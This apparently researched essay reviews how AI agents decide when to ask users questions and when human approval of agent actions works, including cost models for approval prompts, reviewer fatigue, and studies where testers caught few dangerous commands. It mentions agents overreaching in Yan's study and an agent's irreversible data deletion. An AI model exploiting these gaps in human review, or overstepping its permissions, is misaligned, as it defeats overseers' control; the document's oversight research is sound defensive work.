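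Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the agents succeeded slightly less often than with no questions. The design has a serious drawback as a safeguard because the questioning model steps in after the agent has made a tool call and seen the result. A question at that point can't stop the agent from deleting the remote branches if the call has already done so.

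Information gain also doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the agent should do. Learning why a user wants old branches removed may reveal a lot about the user's goal without changing which branches the agent should delete. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore built REVOIR, which estimates the value of a question much as the formula above does. A model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each candidate question, it predicts the user's reply under each meaning, updates the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

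On ambiguous factual questions, versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini. On simulated cooking tasks with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained for those tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterward, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed fewer exchanges. A wrong answer did no lasting harm in that test, so the result supports acting without asking first only where the user can easily correct mistakes.

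REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question can be useful because its answer allows a better second question. Asking which repository the user means may not clarify the instruction by itself, but the answer lets the agent find out who else uses the branches.

Matsnev proposes a method that needs no training. Agents commonly report a single confidence score, which can be low either because the task is hard or because the request is vague. The agent should ask the user a question only when the request is vague. Matsnev's prompt has the agent give two numbers between 0 and 1 at every step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request is. If the second number reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. In the branches case, an agent could be certain how to delete a remote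 branch and still report that the request left it unclear whether to delete it.

Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. His measure, F1, is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and rarely asks about the others. On household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on in later steps. Even with this method, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Across all his tests, the average success rate was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method. He attributes the drop to agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was complete, but the difference is small, and he ran each task only once per method.

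Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train the decision to ask and the content of the question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A fixed copy of the model does the scoring, so that the standard doesn't shift as training goes on. A separate reward covers whether to ask at all:

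| | The agent asks | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions about company accounts and 26.0% of clear ones. Without the reward in the table, those figures fell to 17.1% and 3.6%, so the model asked too rarely. Without the score for content, it still asked about 76.3% of the ambiguous questions, but its answers after asking were less accurate. An untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so more often for clear questions (41.0%) than for ambiguous ones (32.9%). CIGAsk answered questions but did not carry out actions, and its reward penalizes a needless question as much as a missed one. For an agent that can delete things, the penalty for failing to ask should depend on what it is about to do.

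### Too many questions and too few

Going by CIGAsk's results, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Only about 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. The share of unnecessary questions would be even higher if unclear instructions were rarer in practice, and a user who keeps getting pointless questions is likely to stop reading them carefully.

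The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure, on its own, of whether it asks when it should. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes another training method, reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they tell vague instructions from clear ones. Tests should therefore include both kinds, as AgentAbstain does.

Asking too many questions can also make the agent's work worse. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions and found that average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. They suspect that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise found that as agents asked more questions, success stopped improving and a smaller share of the questions were answerable.

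A person who supervises several agents has even less attention to spare. For this case, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can look for a missing fact itself, which uses only its own time, and can keep working while it waits for a reply. If the answer is in a project's documentation, the agent should look there first, but searching won't reveal a preference that the user never wrote down.

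The training methods above all relied on simulated users for their main results, as did the tests of REVOIR and Matsnev's prompt. These users always reply, and usually know what they want. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an incomplete task revealed the full goal, however poor the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against people, who agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But none of these studies measured how people's replies change after a day of questions, or what happens when someone answers "whatever you think is best". In an office, these methods may therefore improve success less than they did in the tests, and their questions may burden people more.

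The worked example suggests a way to ask fewer questions but keep the important ones. The agent does whatever every plausible reading of the instruction includes, provided it can be undone, and asks only about the rest. In the example, it would delete the old local branches after recording how to restore them, list the remote ones, and ask whether to delete those too. The user gets one specific question about the only step that could do serious harm. An agent that didn't notice the ambiguity wouldn't ask, so the harness also needs its own rule for stopping a remote deletion.

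## Choosing when a person must approve

Unlike a clarifying question, an approval prompt doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is missing. But every prompt takes someone's time and prevents harm only if that person spots the mistake.

### The rule for a single action

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of asking. Let *r* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. If the agent acts without approval, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks first, the user pays *c* every time and the reviewer still misses some wrong actions, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is better when

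*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the benefit of asking. The table shows this benefit for three actions, using invented figures. Suppose that reading and answering a prompt takes half a minute.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Benefit with a careful reviewer (*r* = 80%) | Benefit with a careless reviewer (*r* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved copy | 5% | 2 minutes | 0.08 minutes | 0.01 minutes |
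| Email a customer | 2% | 60 minutes | 0.96 minutes | 0.12 minutes |
| Delete a storage volume that nobody can restore | 1% | 6,000 minutes | 48 minutes | 6 minutes |

The file edit doesn't justify the half-minute a review takes. Even with the careful reviewer, a prompt would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 31% of such edits wrong. For the storage volume, a prompt is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than about once in 10,000 deletions. For the email, a prompt is worthwhile with the careful reviewer but not with the careless one.

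The careless reviewer should still see the prompt about the storage volume, since it saves six minutes on average and takes half a minute. But the expected loss falls only from 60 minutes to 54.5, whereas with the careful reviewer it falls to 12.5. With a careless reviewer, approval is a weak safeguard for a dangerous action, and it would be better to delay the deletion or withhold the credential that permits it.

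*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related rule for deciding when a person should check what software has read from a document. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every action, because the losses differ. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies agents that can hand a task to a more senior agent. If the loss from handing over is 1% of the loss from an error, a junior agent about to finish should hand over when its confidence is below a threshold that depends on the senior agent's accuracy. The threshold is 94% when the senior agent is right 95% of the time and 69% when it is right 70% of the time.

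Reviewers also stop harmless actions. If *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops (the false alarm rate) and *D* is the loss from stopping one, the right side of the rule becomes *c* + (1 − *p*)*fD*. Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good emails, losing ten minutes each time. The total loss from asking rises from 0.5 to 0.99 minutes, slightly more than the benefit of 0.96, so the prompt is no longer worthwhile.

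A person may also give the agent wrong information. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that people answer a robot's question correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. Under the paper's assumed penalties, a robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. Doubling the penalty for asking lowers that threshold to 24%.

### Where to check a long task

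The single-action rule leaves out the damage that one mistake can do to later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model where unreviewed errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When the harm from an average action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, a person would review no actions under the single-action rule but about a fifth of them under this model. The parameters are illustrative, and the model assumes that reviewed actions never do harm.

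Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, calculated when during a task people should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final result was right. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

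The model finds the schedule that takes the least time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

T[*i*, *j*] = confirm(*j*) + P(no error) × T\*[*j*] + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (diagnose + correct + redo + T\*[*m* − 1])

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. T\*[*j*] is the expected time from step *j* onward if the later checks are in the best places. The user diagnoses steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. After a correction, the user counts as having confirmed the work up to step *m* − 1 and continues from there. Since the user always checks the last step, the program works backward from there, reusing the times already calculated.

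In the paper's example, an agent performs five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. The program leaves out correction time because the user must correct every error no matter where the checks are placed.

For example, if the user has confirmed step 3 and next checks after step 5, confirming takes one unit of time. There is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong, in which case the user diagnoses one step and redoes two. There is a 12.75% chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong, in which case the user diagnoses two steps and redoes one. Including the checks that follow a correction, the expected time is about 2.4 units. Checking after each of the two steps would take about 3.1, so a single check at the end is faster on average. For a user starting from step 1, Zhou and colleagues' solution puts the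 checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

The best schedule of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model put a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. At 99%, it kept only the final check. The model spaced checks further apart when confirmation was slow, and closer together when diagnosing errors or redoing steps was slow.

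### The experiment with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the model's checks, and seven preferred checking only at the end.

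Almost all of the saving came from early errors, where the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks cut the time by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late, because a late error leaves little work to redo.

Users would probably save less than 13.54% in practice, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained a planted error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, an agent would complete roughly a third of these tasks without error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The saving would be even smaller with a more reliable agent.

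The model also leaves out irreversible harm. It measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so an email to the wrong customer counts as no worse than the wrong item in a basket. Its checks come after a step, when the email has already been sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is. Until then, a harness can use the single-action rule to decide which actions need approval beforehand, and the timing model to schedule checks on work that the agent can redo.

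Another assumption is that users find every error and stay equally alert throughout, but in five of the 40 preliminary trials, participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the step that had caused it.

### Attention as a budget

If reviewers tire, a prompt about a trivial action makes them less likely to catch a dangerous one later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) therefore treats the reviewer's attention as a budget. The paper studies the software that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person for approval.

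Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked, deliberately including many hard cases. He then compared ratings of the same actions by language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This figure doesn't measure agreement between people. The pragmatic rater rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A company that tells its software to stop "risky" actions without defining the word may therefore get very different results from different models or instructions.

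Turan gave a missed action that should have been blocked a cost of 50, a missed action that needed approval a cost of 5, and a needless prompt a cost of 1. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything. He then simulated a reviewer who tires. After *n* prompts, the reviewer's catch rate is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything for the first *C* prompts. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the rate reaches 20% at the 65th prompt.

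| Prompts before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about fewer. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from his assumption that reviewers get steadily worse. He did not observe it in people or fit the curve to any human data. The formula also doesn't allow for reviewers recovering after a break. The best shares of actions to ask about don't apply to ordinary work either, because two-thirds of the actions in the set needed approval or blocking.

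In the single-action rule, *c* should therefore include a prompt's effect on later ones. Suppose the reviewer has passed the limit and will later see the request to delete the storage volume. One extra prompt now lowers the chance of catching a mistake in that deletion by two percentage points, which adds 0.02 × 1% × 6,000 = 1.2 minutes to the expected loss. That is more than the half minute spent on the extra prompt, and more than the benefit of asking about the email. A prompt that seems worthwhile on its own may therefore make the whole set of safeguards worse.

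Reviewing also delays other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay for a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts to check. Below a certain level of risk, the best choice is not to review a draft. Above it, review time should rise with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same amount of time.

### Deny, allow or ask

Most products sort actions using written rules instead of calculating any of this. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement that it calls an approval gate. The harness first blocks any action that matches a "deny" rule, then runs any that matches an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. Because deny rules are checked first, a broad permission, such as one for all Python commands, can't override a prohibition that matches the same action.

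The "deny" setting is appropriate for a harmful action that the task never requires, especially if the reviewer is careless. The "allow" setting is appropriate when an action's expected loss is less than the burden of asking. Huang and Zhou recommend judging actions by their impact and by whether the user can undo them, which together determine *L*. The harness stops safe work if the categories are too coarse, and the rules become hard to maintain if they are too fine.

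Under a simple rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an agent asks for approval when the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than the agent may spend alone. The last two conditions let a person catch irreversible or expensive mistakes even when the agent is confident. The first applies the same threshold to every action, so the agent also asks about doubtful changes that the user could easily undo.

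*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising web-browsing agents in which a model follows written instructions to decide whether an action needs a person's approval. The model should require approval for anything irreversible, harmful or consequential, such as submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase, but not for an ordinary search. If unsure, it should ask. This is sensible for a single action, but asking in every uncertain case can quickly use up the reviewer's attention.

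Leaving the decision to the agent's own model is also unpredictable. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when models acted on their own predictions and when they handed the decision to a person. The thresholds for acting differed by 38 percentage points between two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 between two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds. When the researchers told the models what errors and reviews cost and let them reason at length, their decisions were close to the best possible. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions with known costs, but they suggest putting the costs in the instructions instead of just telling a model to be careful.

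Products also try to reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 21 of them and found that they usually asked about each command by default. Alternatives include permanent permissions, sandboxes, and approving a plan instead of each step, as users of the coding agent Devin do. With a plan, the user makes one decision instead of dozens, but a plan that reads "delete old branches" would not show that the agent was about to delete remote ones. The agent therefore still needs to ask separately before any irreversible step.

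According to the survey, current methods either let the agent do more without asking or depend on a correctly configured sandbox. The survey favours prompts that adapt to the risk of each action, but found no product using them. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model judges each action, comes close.

### What law and official guidance require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most agents that write code or tidy files fall outside this requirement.

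Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, needs two qualified people to confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

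These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

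The article also requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this awareness is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the circumstances of its use cause the bias. A company could train its reviewers well and still send each of them hundreds of prompts a day.

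Singapore's guidance is more specific about when to ask. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that oversees the country's digital industries, tells organisations to decide in advance which of an agent's actions need human approval. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users have set. The first two correspond to a large *L* in the single-action rule, and unusual behaviour suggests a higher *p*. None of these triggers depends on *r*, so an organisation could follow the list and still rely on reviewers who approve almost everything.

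## How well people review what they are asked to approve

The examples for the single-action rule used invented catch rates of 80% for a careful reviewer and 10% for a careless one. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Whether a company's own reviewers would do better depends on why people miss what a prompt shows them.

### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

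Approval fatigue comes from the amount of reviewing, so people may pay less attention even to a prompt that looks unfamiliar. Fewer prompts and regular breaks should help.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps reappearing in the same form. It can happen without tiredness, as when a user stops reading a box that appears once every morning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week. Attention to repeated warnings declined, partly recovered between days, and declined much less when the warnings varied in appearance.

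Automation bias comes from trust in the system that made the proposal, so it can affect even a rested person reading the first prompt of the day, and breaks won't prevent it. The reviewer needs a reason to doubt the particular proposal, such as information from a source other than the agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

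People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also raised false alarms.

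A long run of harmless prompts can produce all four effects at once, so a falling catch rate alone does not show which remedy to try.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

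The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The model reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only the testers or only the model, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
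| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the model had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), very few more than the model would have stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked and 5% of those it allowed. However, Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the model stopped in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

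Testers who met the planted command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time. This looks like fatigue or habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the planted command.

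Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Tiredness built up during the session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure, and cutting the number of prompts might only bring the catch rate back to about 17%. The tiring reviewer in Turan's simulation caught everything at first, and its catch rate never fell below 20%, which is still higher than these testers' early rate.

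At a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompt before deleting a storage volume in the earlier example is still worthwhile, because it takes half a minute and saves about eight minutes on average. But it lowers the expected loss only from 60 minutes to about 52. The prompt before emailing a customer would not be worthwhile, because it would take thirty seconds and save about ten on average.

### What could explain the low catch rate

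Anthropic sells the model reviewer that did well in the comparison, and it decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. If some of them looked dangerous only to a security specialist, the testers would have done worse even if they were paying attention. The post does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot check this. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the margin of error with 1,053 people is about two percentage points. The company's interest does not explain why 910 people clicked "allow", but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

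The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have approved the command because deleting everything in an environment built for a study harms nobody. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who use agents, three of whom said they pay less attention to requests in a controlled environment such as a sandbox. Low stakes could have reduced the catch rate throughout the experiment, but they don't readily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes didn't change during a session.

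Low stakes do not always produce such poor results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, although they had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers.

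Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. Bad actions were also much more common among Yan's prompts, at seven in 18, but they were milder and some were arguably helpful. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

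Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is impossible to say whether some testers were consistently careful. The rarity of the planted commands probably also contributed to the low catch rate. In laboratory searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of trials or fewer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect, and nobody had told the testers to expect a planted command. Harmful commands are also rare in ordinary work, so a low catch rate due to rarity would probably carry over to it.

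Participants in Yan's other two groups saw about ten prompts instead of 18 and did no better. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach. In the other group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach that the prompts showed them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The cause of this difference is uncertain, because Yan added people to the group after random assignment had ended and the prompts depended on each participant's rules. Fatigue also has little time to build up in sessions this short, or in those of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers made 12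 decisions each.

Developers guarding their own production data may well catch more than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show how much more. A company that relies on approval would have to measure that with its own reviewers.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That is possible, but the rate would also be high if nearly all the requests were harmless.

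The share of prompts people approve doesn't show how well they review them. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 prompts concern a harmful action. A careful reviewer who refuses eight of those and 22 harmless actions approves 97% overall, as does a careless reviewer who refuses one harmful action and 29 harmless ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which actions were harmful. Users do refuse plans far more often than single commands, so they don't approve everything an agent proposes.

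Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention, though people may not describe their own habits accurately. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. If they do, they review dangerous requests more carefully than their average attention to prompts suggests.

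*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). A company therefore cannot assume that developers who review code carefully also review commands carefully. The effects of a command, such as a deleted database, may never appear in the code.

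People who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and face more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less care than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey cannot establish causation, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about accidents will be enough.

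*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes halved. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

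Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rising approval better than well-earned trust does, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on and people usually comment less on work they approve. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had.

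### Lost vigilance or a different kind of supervision

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, more experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

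Anthropic's preferred explanation for the figures is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise takes them to mean that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. The figures could also mean that people lose vigilance and stop checking.

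The rise in interruptions only partly supports this reading. Users who approve each command can object by refusing it, but those who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be objections that would otherwise have been refusals. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they had never wanted.

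Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This counts against the idea that experienced users have replaced approval with closer monitoring. However, 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, and only 34% named a risky or destructive command among their reasons.

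Both readings can be right, but for different kinds of mistakes. Someone watching an agent rewrite the wrong part of a program may have several minutes to notice and stop it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and interrupting the agent afterward would not have restored the data. Users who switch to monitoring therefore still need a safeguard that stops the agent before it does anything irreversible.

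An agent's own pauses provide some protection. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to request missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%). The study does not show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

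The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from a separate part of the study, a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude judged each call from its context, without knowing whether it was part of a test or what other checks the customer had. The share among Claude Code's approval prompts could be quite different. If it were similar, a reviewer would see about one irreversible action in every 125 prompts, and most of those would be actions the user wanted. The rarity of irreversible actions limits the number of accidents, but it also makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert for one the user didn't want.

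People also seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. The study found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Phone permissions, browser warnings and clinical alerts

People paid little attention to permission requests long before AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screens that listed what a phone app could access before the user installed it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. In a survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Most people would therefore have misunderstood part of the list even if they had read it.

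A familiar appearance can also lead people to approve a prompt. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy program. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licences. If the same happens with agents, people could carry the habit of approving harmless prompts in one program over to a dangerous prompt in another, and new users might have the habit from the first day.

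But people do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings that the browser could not confirm a site's identity, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Identity warnings often appear on harmless sites, and Chrome repeated them, whereas Firefox let users store a permanent exception. The large differences between warnings and between browsers suggest that design and false alarms affect whether people heed a warning.

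Doctors have the same problem with software that warns them about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so these figures, like the 97% approval rate, don't measure mistakes.

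*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians to separate the causes of alert fatigue. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. The study found no effect of workload as such, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that removing repeated prompts should come before lightening the reviewer's other work.

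### When people trust the system's advice

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of research on pilots, control-room operators and others who work with automated systems. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of such a system, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system fails to report and to follow its wrong advice. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

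A developer who approves commands while writing something else is in the kind of situation that leads to complacency. The review also gives reason to doubt that a company could solve the problem by telling reviewers to be careful. The European Union's AI Act partly takes this approach by requiring awareness of automation bias.

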